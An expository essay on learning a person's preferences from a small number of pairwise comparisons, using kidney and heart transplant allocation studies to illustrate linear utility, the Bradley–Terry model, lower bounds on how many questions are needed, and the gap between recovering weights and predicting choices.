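# Approximate and Exact Models of a Person's Preferences from a Small Number of Pairwise Comparisons

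## Learning what someone wants from choices between two options

Preference elicitation means asking people structured questions to build a model of what they value. Economists, psychologists, market researchers and computer scientists all do it. A popular format is the comparison query, in which a researcher shows a person two options and asks which one they prefer. After enough queries, the researcher fits a mathematical model to the answers and uses it to predict what the person would choose in cases the queries didn't cover.

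*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a comparison query from research on kidney allocation. The participant must choose which of two patients who need a transplant should get the only kidney.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 |
| Life years gained | 25 | 25 |
| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 |
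| Years waiting | 5 | 1 |

Both patients would gain 25 years of life, so life expectancy doesn't favor either one. Patient A has three elderly people to look after and has waited four years longer, while Patient B would work twenty more hours a week. A participant who picks A shows that, in this choice, they give the dependents and the waiting time together more weight than the extra work hours.

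The query comes from a study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They gave each participant sixty queries per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most of the queries paired patients with randomly drawn characteristics. (The study also listed each patient's degree of obesity, which the example leaves out.) With sixty answers from one person, the researchers could look for the set of numbers, one per characteristic, that best accounted for the choices. They could then use those few numbers to predict the person's choice for every other pair of patients the study's categories allow. They counted 5,760,000 possible pairs.

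### Preferences, utility and weights

A preference relation records, for any two options, which one the person prefers or that they are indifferent. Theorists usually require it to be complete, meaning that it covers every pair, and transitive: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When both conditions hold and the number of options is finite, a utility function can always represent the preferences by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. No utility function can represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

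The word "utility" here does not imply utilitarian ethics, though some readers take it to. As Keswani and colleagues point out, a utility function can describe a participant who gives patients lower scores for past misbehaviour, which is hardly a utilitarian consideration.

The kidney study allows for more than two thousand distinct patients, and nobody can learn a separate number for each from sixty answers. So researchers assume some structure. They describe every option by its attributes, the measured properties such as years waiting, and they usually assume linear utility: multiply each attribute by a weight and add the results. For the four attributes in the table,

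u = (w₁ × work hours) + (w₂ × life years) + (w₃ × dependents) + (w₄ × years waiting).

Suppose a participant's weights are 0.02 per work hour, 0.10 per life year, 0.30 per dependent and 0.15 per year waiting. Patient A scores 0.2 + 2.5 + 0.9 + 0.75 = 4.35. Patient B scores 0.6 + 2.5 + 0 + 0.15 = 3.25. The participant picks A, which scores 1.1 higher.

Life years add 2.5 to both totals and cancel, so the answer to this query gives no information about how much the participant values them. Yet over the range of values in the study, life years matter most to our invented participant, since moving from 0 to 25 years gained shifts utility more than any change in the other three attributes. The answer establishes only that three dependents plus four years of waiting count for more than twenty hours of work.

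### Why researchers ask for choices instead of numbers

A score from 0 to 100 for the strength of a patient's claim to a kidney can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two patients supplies a single bit. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether the extra precision is real. They ran seven experiments with 100 people each, randomly assigning each person to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger value. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. When people estimated distances between cities, 46% of the converted answers were wrong, against 17% of the direct comparisons. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks, usually by a wide margin.

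But most of those tasks had a correct answer, unlike questions of preference. In the two closest to matters of taste, rating advertising taglines and judging the relevance of search results, Shah and colleagues could only measure how often people disagreed with each other. Comparisons had a smaller advantage there, with 29% disagreement against 31% for scores on the taglines, and 22% against 27% on the search results. Their theoretical analysis also suggests that comparisons give better estimates overall only if they are sufficiently less noisy than scores, because each comparison holds less information.

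Another complaint about scores is that people use the scale differently. In conference reviewing, the setting of *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018), one reviewer's numbers may not be comparable with another's. A study of machine-generated gestures, *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), found a reliability coefficient across raters of 0.77 for pairwise choices and 0.62 for rating scales. Disagreement between people doesn't matter for a model of one person, but drift in how that person uses the scale does. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image-rating project whose researchers needed eight additional experiments to bring the scores from seven sessions onto one scale. A participant choosing between two patients doesn't use a scale, so this kind of drift can't occur, although their preferences may still change.

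### Order without magnitude

A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. Our participant picks A because 4.35 is larger than 3.25. They would make the same choice if the utilities were 435 and 3, or the cubes of the original values. Any increasing transformation of the utilities, meaning any rule that always turns larger numbers into larger numbers, gives the same choices among sure options (options that involve no gamble). Economists call utility ordinal when only the order of the numbers has meaning, and cardinal when the sizes of the gaps also have meaning. Vilfredo Pareto argued for the ordinal view at the start of the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons because nobody had an accurate way to measure quantities of pleasure.

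Although choices reveal only order, a researcher can extract weights from them by assuming that the utility function is linear. The cube of a linear utility function predicts the same choices, but it is not linear, so the assumption rules it out. A rich enough set of choices can then determine the ratios between weights. For the invented participant, one dependent is worth two years of waiting or fifteen weekly hours of work.

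The choices don't determine the overall size of the weights, because multiplying every weight by ten makes every utility ten times larger but changes no choice. Boerstler and colleagues therefore rescaled each participant's weights to a common length before comparing priorities. Under linear utility, error-free answers can reveal at most the exchange rates between attributes, not how much the participant cares about the attributes overall.

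### The Bradley–Terry model of imperfect answers

So far the participant has never slipped. Real people sometimes answer the same query differently on different days, most often when the options are close, and a model that forbids this will fail on the first contradiction. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap in utility into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

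The formula gives a probability of 0.50 for a gap of 0, 0.73 for a gap of 1, and 0.95 for a gap of 3. Our participant, whose gap is 1.1, would choose patient A about 75% of the time and patient B the rest of the time, even though their values stay the same.

Only the difference between utilities enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every utility has no effect, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. But if all the participant's weights double, the difference becomes 2.2 and the probability of choosing A rises from 0.75 to 0.90. The more probable option in each pair stays the same, but the participant chooses it more consistently. The overall size of the weights, which had no meaning for a person who never errs, therefore now measures consistency. Two people with identical exchange rates between attributes will have weights of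 different sizes if one is careful and the other erratic.

To fit the model to one person, Boerstler and colleagues put the linear utility function into the formula. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A then equals a weighted sum of the differences between the patients. In this example, the differences are −20 work hours, 0 life years, +3 dependents and +4 years waiting. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is usually fitted by finding the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

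The gaps between options in a Bradley–Terry model measure how reliably people choose one option over the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a good reason not to read these gaps as cardinal utilities. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same in both cases, so the model assigns almost the same gap, although the improvement in medical advice matters far more.

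How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people to compare eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs. They used the exponential form of the model, in which scores are positive and the ratio of two scores gives the odds of choosing one profile over the other. The top profile scored 1 and the next 0.236, but the researchers warned that this did not make saving the first patient more than four times as important. Replacing the scores with almost equal, evenly spaced ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) hardly changed who received a kidney in a simulated exchange.

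That is reassuring for an application that needs little more than a ranking. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm used the scores only to break ties between solutions that served the same number of patients. They chose not to use the scores to weigh two favoured patients against three less favoured ones, because no participant had answered a question of that kind.

### From Thurstone's weights to sixty answers

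The idea of measuring the distance between two items by how inconsistently people compare them goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He considered people who compare handwriting samples or lift small cylinders to say which is heavier. The same observer judges the same pair differently at different times. Thurstone supposed that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a typical value, and he used the proportion of judgments in favour of each item to place the two on a scale. An even split puts them at the same point, and a more lopsided split puts them further apart.

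Thurstone's model uses the normal curve where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. They also trace the Bradley–Terry formula to the 1920s, when Ernst Zermelo devised it to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

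Thurstone assumed an observer who judges every pair often enough to produce a proportion, and he mentioned several hundred lifts of a single cylinder. A participant in the kidney study sees most pairs only once, which is not enough to produce a proportion. In place of repeated judgments, the study assumes a linear model in which the same few weights govern every query, so an answer about one pair of patients also bears on all the others. If the linear form is wrong, the estimates are wrong too.

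### Where the method is in use

Consumer research adopted paired comparisons early. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends them where no natural measuring scale exists, as with taste or smell, and where tasters tire if they must judge many samples at once. In an example from his 1952 work with Terry, two judges compared roasts from hogs raised on three diets. One judge chose the first diet once in fifteen comparisons, and the other chose it seven times in fifteen. The pooled totals for the three diets were 8, 12 and 10, which suggest only weak preferences and don't reflect either judge's choices.

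Studies of moral preferences most often use organ allocation as their case, though they also use dilemmas for self-driving cars and questions about which algorithmic predictions are fair. A charity evaluator can ask donors or staff the same sort of question, for instance whether to prevent one child's death or to double the income of some number of poor households. Developers of AI language models use the method at a much larger scale. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and, as Fang and colleagues describe, a learned reward function replaces the utility function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

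A reward function fitted to many people's choices can draw on a great deal of data, but a model of one person has to rest on that person's own answers. The participant's patience limits how many there are, even if careful selection of the queries makes each one more informative. Sixty answers is a typical number. The fitting procedure turns them into a weight for every attribute and can report each weight to any number of decimal places, whether or not the answers justify that precision, so the decimal places are no guide to how much is known about the person.

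## How much a few answers can determine

A few dozen comparison queries can only approximate a person's weights, even if the person's preferences fit the linear model exactly and never change, and the person answers every query without error. Each query has two possible answers, so N queries can produce at most 2^N different transcripts (complete records of the answers). Any fitting method turns each transcript into one estimate, so it can return at most 2^N different estimates. The weights can take any value in a continuous range, so almost every possible respondent has weights that the method can't return.

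Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't raise the limit of 2^N transcripts for N queries, because those answers determine the next query, which again has two possible answers.

Sixty answers allow about 10^18 different transcripts, though, so counting alone doesn't show that the estimate will be bad. How accurate the estimate can be depends on how many weights the researcher has to find.

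### Two attributes and one unknown weight

With two attributes there is only one number to find. Suppose a participant judges patients by life years gained and years waiting, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and gives life years a weight of w and waiting time a weight of 1 − w. (Choices reveal only the ratio of the weights, so making them add up to one loses nothing.) Patient A leads by p on life years, and patient B leads by q on waiting time. The participant picks A if wp is larger than (1 − w)q, which is the same as

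w > q / (p + q).

So every query tests whether w exceeds a threshold, which the researcher sets by choosing the two leads. The threshold is 0.5 if the leads are equal, and 0.25 if A leads by 0.9 and B by 0.3.

Suppose the true weight w is 0.3. The researcher first tests 0.5, and the participant picks B, so w is below 0.5. At 0.25 the participant picks A, so w is between 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.375 they pick B, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.375. Each answer halves the interval, so after ten answers it is 1/1024 wide, running from about 0.2998 to 0.3008. A researcher who guesses the midpoint is off by at most 1/2048. That is accurate enough for most practical purposes, but it doesn't determine w exactly, and an eleventh answer would only halve the interval again.

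A participant who could report exact indifference would reveal w immediately if a threshold equalled it. But repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1 tests only fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, such as 3/8 or 5/16, so it never tests 0.3.

Ten perfect halvings are also the best case. Once the researcher knows that w lies between 0.25 and 0.5, a query with a threshold of 0.8 adds no information, because its answer is already certain. In the extreme case, one patient in the pair leads on both attributes, and anyone with positive weights picks that patient. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses such pairs to show that a researcher with no control over the queries may learn nothing about the weights from any number of error-free answers.

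### Cutting the consistent set with planes

With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle. Each corner stands for a person who cares about one attribute only, and the centre for someone who gives all three the same weight. Every query corresponds to a straight line, the one where

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ = 0,

with Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ standing for the differences between the two options. People whose weights lie on the line are indifferent, and people on opposite sides of it choose differently. If the line crosses the triangle, the participant's answer rules out everything on one side. After several answers the consistent set is a polygon somewhere inside the triangle. Four attributes give a tetrahedron cut by planes, and the same geometry continues in higher dimensions, where nobody can draw it.

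This picture also shows why the consistent set never shrinks to a point. If the participant strictly prefers the option they pick in every query, each chosen option has higher utility than the alternative, and a small enough change in the weights keeps it higher. Someone with slightly different weights would therefore have given the same answers. Even a large change can leave the answers the same. In the kidney example, the invented participant who chose patient A had a weight of 0.02 per work hour, but any value from 0 up to 0.075 leads to the same choice when the other weights are held fixed.

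The shape of the consistent set matters as well as its size. Suppose the researcher asks only about trade-offs between life years and waiting time. Each answer may halve the area of the consistent set, and together the answers can determine the ratio of those two weights very precisely. But the set becomes a long sliver in which the third weight could still be almost anything between 0 and 1.

The polyhedral method, well known in market research, picks each query to cut the consistent set roughly in half. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) say in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* that its cuts can be nearly parallel, and that it was an open question whether the set always closes in on a single point. Their variant makes cuts at right angles to each other. They prove that the greatest distance across the set then falls by at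 least a fixed proportion every round. This is fast, but the distance never reaches zero.

### The minimum number of questions

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, derive a lower bound on the number of questions needed to reach a given accuracy, however the questions are chosen. They state it for errors in utility, but the argument works equally well for weight error.

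A researcher wants to estimate any person's weight vector (the complete list of weights) to within a tolerance ε. A packing is a set of as many weight vectors as possible, with every two more than 2ε apart. If two people with different vectors from the packing produced the same transcript, the researcher would have to give them the same estimate. That estimate could not be within ε of both vectors, so it would be too far off for at least one person. Every vector in the packing therefore needs its own transcript, and 2^N must be at least as large as the number of vectors in the packing.

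Because the weights add up to one, d attributes leave d − 1 free numbers. The packing then holds at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) vectors, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/ε) + log₂ c,

so the number of questions has to grow in proportion to d log(1/ε). For eight attributes and a tolerance of 0.05, the first term is 7 × 4.32, or about 30 questions. The table gives the same term for other cases.

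| Attributes | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 8 | 23 | 30 | 47 |
| 16 | 50 | 65 | 100 |

These figures ignore the constant, which isn't negligible. N questions allow 2^N possible estimates, and every weight vector must be within the tolerance of at least one of them. With eight attributes and a tolerance of 0.05, a comparison of volumes shows that this takes at least 18 questions. Ge and colleagues' procedure, which halves the range of possible weights along one direction at a time, would need at most 42 if every cut fell exactly in the middle. So 30 is about the right size, but it isn't a precise requirement.

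A tolerance of 0.05 isn't especially strict. Eight weights that add up to 1 have an average of 0.125, so the estimate can be wrong by 40% of the average weight. Halving the tolerance requires seven more questions, and adding a ninth attribute requires about four more.

In practice, people need more questions than the minimum. Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people to compare heart transplant systems on six attributes, choosing each question based on the earlier answers and stopping at a tolerance of 0.05. Participants answered 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. For six attributes, the first term of the formula gives 22 questions, or 14 after accounting for the option to answer "too close to call". The 0.05 guarantee also assumes that participants answer without error.

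The same formula also gives the best accuracy that a fixed number of answers allows. The kidney study had five attributes, which leaves four free numbers, and used sixty answers. That is enough to halve the range of each number fifteen times, for a tolerance of roughly 1/32,000. Counting therefore rules out exact weights but not very accurate ones. The study couldn't approach that accuracy because it drew most of its pairs at random and relied on people, whose answers aren't perfectly reliable.

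The study was also limited because its patients came from a fixed set of categories, so its queries could divide the set of weight vectors consistent with the answers only in certain places. Even if a participant answered every possible pair without error, a small region of possible weight vectors would remain. All the vectors in that region rank the patients in the same order, so the researcher would know the participant's ranking of those patients exactly but the weights only approximately.

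### Exact rankings of short lists

A finite list of options has a finite number of possible rankings, so a finite number of answers can identify the right one. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, notes that this is the same task as sorting a list using only comparisons between two items. Ten items can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Twenty-one answers can distinguish only 2,097,152 cases, so the researcher needs at least 22.

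Twenty-two comparisons are also enough to rank ten items. Stober and Weiß (2022) report in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* that a sorting procedure Ford and Johnson published in 1959 reaches the counting minimum for every list of up to eleven items. With ten items, the procedure skips more than half of the 45 pairs because transitivity already settles them.

Sorting fifteen items takes at least 41 comparisons, out of 105 possible pairs. Longer lists sometimes need more than the counting minimum. For twelve items that minimum is 29, but a computer search in the 1960s showed that 30 comparisons are needed and always enough. Stober and Weiß ran a much larger search and found that sixteen items need 46, one more than both the counting minimum and the number conjectured by the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

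Freedman and colleagues' study used eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. A perfectly consistent participant could have stopped after 16 well-chosen pairs, because those answers would determine the other 12. With real people, the extra answers are still useful because they may contradict the others.

A sixty-question session is long enough to rank 18 patients exactly, which takes 54 comparisons. Ranking all the possible patients in the kidney study would take over 19,000 comparisons if the researcher assumed only that preferences are transitive.

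### Single-peaked preferences

A researcher needs far fewer questions if they can rule out most rankings beforehand. One well-studied restriction, single-peaked preferences, applies to options that lie on a line, such as possible budget sizes. A person with single-peaked preferences has a favourite size and, on each side of it, prefers sizes closer to it.

In Conitzer's procedure for this case, the researcher first asks the person to compare two neighbouring sizes near the middle. If the person prefers the larger one, their favourite must be at least that large, so a single answer eliminates half the list. With ten sizes, four such questions find the favourite. The second choice must be one of the favourite's two neighbours, and one more question determines which. Each later choice must also be next to the sizes already ranked, so it takes at most one question to find. The procedure needs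 at most 12 questions for ten options, compared with 22 for an arbitrary ranking.

An even stronger assumption is that the person has a position on the line and ranks options purely by distance from it. In Conitzer's example, the person is at 0.52 and the five options are at 0.02, 0.42, 0.46, 0.78 and 0.92. The person prefers 0.92 to 0.02, so they must be above the midpoint of those two, 0.47. They also prefer 0.46 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.78, which puts them below 0.62 and then below 0.60. No other pair has its midpoint between 0.47 and 0.60, so these three answers determine the whole ranking. Without the assumption, ranking five options would take seven answers. Here too the ranking is exact, although the person's position is known only to within 0.13.

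The reduction in comparisons depends entirely on the assumption about the person's preferences. Conitzer describes someone who wants a budget to be as large as possible up to 500, but would rather have no budget than one of 501. This person's preferences are single-peaked, but they don't rank options by distance from their favorite. A procedure that assumes they do would return a complete ranking that is badly wrong, and it might well stop before any answer exposed the mistake. Conitzer knew of no empirical study of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked.

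### Why monotonicity is too weak an assumption

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that assuming only a monotone utility function leaves far too much about a person's preferences undetermined. A utility function is monotone if an improvement in one attribute never makes an option worse, and few people would object to that for attributes such as life years gained. It is therefore a natural candidate for a cautious researcher, who may want a weaker assumption than linear utility.

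The proof uses options that score equally well on exactly half of the attributes and zero on the others. With eight attributes there are 70 such options, and with twenty there are 184,756. Each option scores higher than every other on some attribute and lower on another, so monotonicity places no restriction on which of them a person finds acceptable. Whether the person accepts each option is a separate yes-or-no fact, and learning all of these facts takes at least one answer per option. By comparison, the first term of the formula for linear utility gives about 82 questions for twenty attributes at a tolerance of 0.05.

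The proposition concerns a task easier than learning a whole utility function. Two people each have a monotone utility function that gives every option either 0 or 1, and a procedure must find an option with the highest total. If both people give some option a 1, the procedure must find such an option. It could therefore be used to solve a standard communication problem, in which two people each hold part of a long list and want to know whether their parts overlap. They can't do this reliably without exchanging a number of bits proportional to the length of the list. Here the length of the list grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and so does the information the procedure needs, even if it is allowed to fail a third of the time.

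This is an artificial worst case. Real people probably don't have all-or-nothing utility functions with thousands of unrelated exceptions, and an assumption somewhere between monotone and linear could be believable and still require a manageable number of answers. Still, the result explains why researchers with sixty answers use a linear model, because under monotonicity alone those answers would determine the person's preference in very few of the other pairs.

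### What happens when the questions never run out

Economists have also studied what happens as the number of questions grows without limit. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) imagine an experimenter who offers a subject more and more choices between two options. At each stage, the experimenter picks any preference relation that agrees with all the subject's answers so far. Chambers and his coauthors prove that, under certain conditions, these picks converge to a single preference relation, no matter which consistent ones the experimenter chooses. If the subject's own preference relation is among those the experimenter considers, the picks converge to it.

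One condition is that the options in Alice's questions eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that she eventually asks about every pair of the options she uses. Another is that the preferences she considers are locally strict, meaning that whenever someone finds x at least as good as y, there are options very near x and y, one of which they strictly prefer to the other. This condition excludes broad regions of indifference. It is needed because someone who is indifferent between x and y may still choose x, so a person who was indifferent between everything could have given any answers.

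Alice's set of candidate preferences must also be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members. An example from Chambers and colleagues shows what goes wrong without this condition. Bob prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and Alice never asks about 0 itself. She fits a utility function that is as high at 0 as at 1, drops to its minimum just above 0, and rises steadily from there. The function agrees with every answer as long as the drop ends before the smallest number she has asked about. When she asks about smaller numbers, she can move the drop closer to 0, so she can go on forever without discovering that Bob likes 0 least.

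So even with unlimited data, the set of candidates must be restricted. Expected-utility preferences, which are linear in the probabilities of the prizes, meet the conditions. But we can't tell from convergence in the limit how far off Alice is after sixty answers. For subjects who make errors and questions drawn at random, Chambers and colleagues derive how many questions guarantee a given accuracy. With lotteries over three prizes, and errors that become rarer in step with the gap in utility, halving the tolerance multiplies that number by about a million. The number is an upper bound on the questions needed, and probably a very pessimistic one.

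Utility functions are harder to recover than preferences. *Preference Identification* (2018), an early version of the same paper, proves that any consistent preference estimate converges to the truth, but proves this for utility functions only with a suitable selection of estimates. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show that even when theory allows just one utility function for each preference relation, the fitted functions can agree with larger and larger sets of answers and still fail to approach the true one. They also prove that recovery is possible for several standard models of choice under uncertainty when the options are sums of money, because everyone can agree that more money is better.

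### Graded answers

A researcher can get more from each question by letting people say how strong their preference is. If the possible answers are "A is much better", "A is slightly better" and the same two for B, then N questions have 4^N possible sequences of answers. Eight attributes then take 15 questions instead of 30, provided the person uses all four answers about equally often.

The two-attribute example shows how graded answers can reduce the number of questions. Patient A leads by 0.5 on life years, patient B leads by 0.5 on waiting time, and w is again 0.3, so patient B's total is higher by 0.2. Suppose the participant says "much better" whenever the gap exceeds 0.25. Here they answer "B is slightly better", and a researcher who knows that threshold can conclude that w lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Reaching the same conclusion from plain choices took two questions.

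Grades also make some otherwise useless questions informative. If one patient leads on every attribute, the choice is known in advance, but whether that patient is slightly or much better depends on the weights.

Graded answers can provide some of the cardinal information that plain choices lack. In *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021) consider a researcher who wants to know how a person orders ten outcomes and which differences between outcomes matter more to them. Asking about every pair of outcomes takes 45 questions, but asking directly about every comparison of differences takes 4,950. They propose recording the strength of each preference along with the choice, either by asking for a label or by timing the answer, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger.

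Using response times or strength labels requires assumptions that using choices alone does not. Response times indicate preference strength only if a slow answer means a weak preference, and a participant who stops to reread the table will look nearly indifferent. Labels require the person to apply them consistently, and even then they give only an approximation, because two preferences with the same label may differ in strength.

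The researcher also has to know where "slightly" ends and "much" begins. If the participant in the example says "much better" for any gap above 0.15, their answer changes to "B is much better". A researcher who still believes the boundary is 0.25 will wrongly conclude that w is below 0.25. The researcher can estimate the boundary from the answers instead, but that adds another unknown besides the weights. If the boundary shifts during a session, the graded question has the same weakness as a rating scale.

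## Recovering a person's weights versus predicting their choices

A fitted model can match most of a person's choices and still be wrong about what the person values. Keswani and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of accuracy. A model may recover the person's utility function, or it may only make the same decisions as that function in a large number of comparisons. Anyone who lets the model decide for the person also needs to measure regret, the utility the person loses through the model's choices.

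### Three formulas

Let w be the person's true weights and ŵ the estimated ones, both rescaled to the same overall size, and let u and û be the corresponding utility functions. With d attributes, the weight error is

‖ŵ − w‖ = √((ŵ₁ − w₁)² + … + (ŵ_d − w_d)²).

Prediction accuracy is a probability,

P(u and û favour the same option),

for a pair drawn at random from some collection of comparisons. Regret is an average over decisions,

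E[u(a) − u(b)],

where a is the option with the highest true utility and b is the option the fitted model picks. A decision adds nothing to regret if the model picks the best option, and very little if it picks one that is almost as good.

The weight error depends only on the person's weights and the fitted weights. Prediction accuracy and regret also depend on which cases the researcher includes, so the same fitted model can score well on one set of cases and badly on another.

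In their simulations, Keswani and colleagues measured both the distance between the learned and true weights and the share of 1,000 new comparisons on which the model agreed with the simulated respondent. They could do this because they had set the true weights. A researcher studying a real person sees only answers, so can't measure the weight error or the regret directly. Even prediction accuracy is hard to measure, because Ge and colleagues define it as agreement with the person's true utility, and real answers contain slips. If a participant slips on 10% of the questions, a model with the true weights will match only 90% of their answers.

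### One error measured three ways

Suppose a participant gives equal weights of 0.5 to life years gained and years waiting, with both attributes rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the fitted weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the model gives life years 1.5 times as much weight as waiting time.

The participant and the model disagree only if one patient leads on life years and trails on waiting time by 1 to 1.5 times that lead. For example, suppose the lead is 0.4 and the deficit is 0.5. With the participant's weights, the deficit counts for more (0.25 against 0.20), so the participant picks the other patient. With the model's weights, the lead counts for more (0.24 against 0.20), so the model picks the patient who gains more years.

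How often such pairs come up depends on the questions. Suppose the differences between patients are spread evenly over all directions, and draw each one as an arrow on a plane, with life years on the horizontal axis and waiting time on the vertical. The participant is indifferent along one line through the centre, at right angles to their weights, and the model is indifferent along another. They disagree on the arrows that fall between the two lines. The angle θ between the lines is the same as the angle between the two sets of weights, so

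cos θ = (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.707 × 0.721) = 0.981,

which gives θ = 11.3°. The arrows between the lines fill two opposite wedges of 11.3° each, so the disagreement is 11.3/180, or about 6% of comparisons. The rule also holds with more attributes: *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) gives the error as the angle divided by π (180° in radians) for differences spread evenly over a sphere, and *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) derives it from the sphere's rotational symmetry.

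In half of these comparisons, one patient leads on both attributes, so the model can't be wrong. Among the pairs with a trade-off, the disagreement is 12.6%. A study with many pairs without a trade-off will therefore report higher prediction accuracy for the same weights.

The regret is smaller still, because the two disagree mostly on pairs of nearly equal utility. If all the differences have the same length, the model loses a share (1 − cos θ)/2 of the available utility, or about 1% here. A model that always picked the worse patient would lose 100%. The table applies the same formulas to other fitted weights for this participant.

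| Fitted weights | Life years relative to waiting | Wrong choices | Share of utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.2 times | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 times | 6% | 1% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.3 times | 12% | 4% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 4 times | 17% | 7% |

The share of wrong choices is proportional to the angle, and for small angles the regret is proportional to the square of the angle. Halving a small angle therefore halves the number of mistakes and cuts the regret to about a quarter. The weights should be interpreted with caution, though, because a model can predict most choices correctly even when its weights are far off. In the last row, the participant cares equally about life years and waiting time, but the model gives life years four times as much weight and still makes the right choice 83% of the time.

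### What random questions can teach

Ge and colleagues prove that a researcher can learn to predict choices from randomly drawn questions if the answers contain no errors. For any distribution of questions, the number of answers needed is of the order

(1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model mispredicts at most a fraction ε of new comparisons drawn from the same distribution.

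The proof treats each question as a point whose coordinates are the differences between the two options. The person's weights define a plane through the origin, and each answer shows which side of the plane the point is on. Learning a dividing plane from labelled points is an old, solved problem. A model that is wrong on more than a share ε of comparisons has at most a (1 − ε)^N chance of agreeing with all N random answers. There are infinitely many candidate planes, but they can divide N points in only a limited number of ways, so with enough answers it is unlikely that any bad model still fits.

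For five attributes, with ε and δ both 0.05, the expression comes to about 160 answers, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Halving the permitted error doubles this number. But when the questions are well chosen and the answers contain no errors, halving the error in the weights takes only a fixed number of extra questions.

The theorem gives no guarantee about the weights. If one option is better on every attribute in every pair, as in Ge and colleagues' example described earlier, any positive weights predict choices with 100% accuracy. Yet a person who cares only about life years has weights (1, 0), and a person who cares only about waiting time has weights (0, 1). These weights are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 (about 0.71) away from one of them.

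That is an extreme set of questions. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) covers a much more favourable case, where the differences vary equally in every direction and thin out smoothly away from the centre, as in a bell curve. The share of questions on which the model and the person disagree is then at least a constant times the angle between their weights, so a model that predicts well must have nearly the right weights. Real patients may be far from meeting this condition because their attributes are correlated. If the patients who would gain the most years are always the youngest, a model can shift weight between age and life years without changing many predictions.

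A researcher who chooses the questions can avoid the problem. Ge and colleagues' halving procedure encloses the weights in a small box with sides of length 2ε/√(d − 1). The centre of the box is within ε of every point inside it, so it estimates the true weights to within ε. The procedure needs on the order of d log(√d/ε) questions.

### How noise can help and hurt

Random errors in a person's answers make even prediction harder. In the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, the chance of a wrong answer rises smoothly to one half as the two options approach equal utility. Ge and colleagues call this kind of noise continuous at zero, and they prove that under it no method can guarantee accurate predictions for every distribution of questions with a manageable number of answers. Their proof uses a case in which every question is the same nearly tied pair. With a utility gap of 0.02, the Bradley–Terry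 formula gives a 50.5% chance that the person picks the better option, and it would take about 27,000 answers to be 95% sure that the majority favours it. The number of answers needed grows without limit as the gap shrinks towards zero.

This result depends on counting a mistake about a near-tie as a full mistake. The same mistake has a regret of 0.02, so someone who only wants good decisions shouldn't need to worry about the proof. Ge and colleagues also show that predictions become learnable again if the questions are spread out enough to make near-ties rare.

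Weights can also be learned from noisy answers if the researcher chooses the questions. Ge and colleagues' procedure asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. If the vote stays close to even, the true weights must be close to the plane the question tests. For five attributes, a tolerance of 0.05, weights that add up to one and standard Bradley–Terry noise, the guarantee requires more than 100,000 repetitions of each question. Learning the weights this way is therefore possible in principle, but no participant could answer that many questions.

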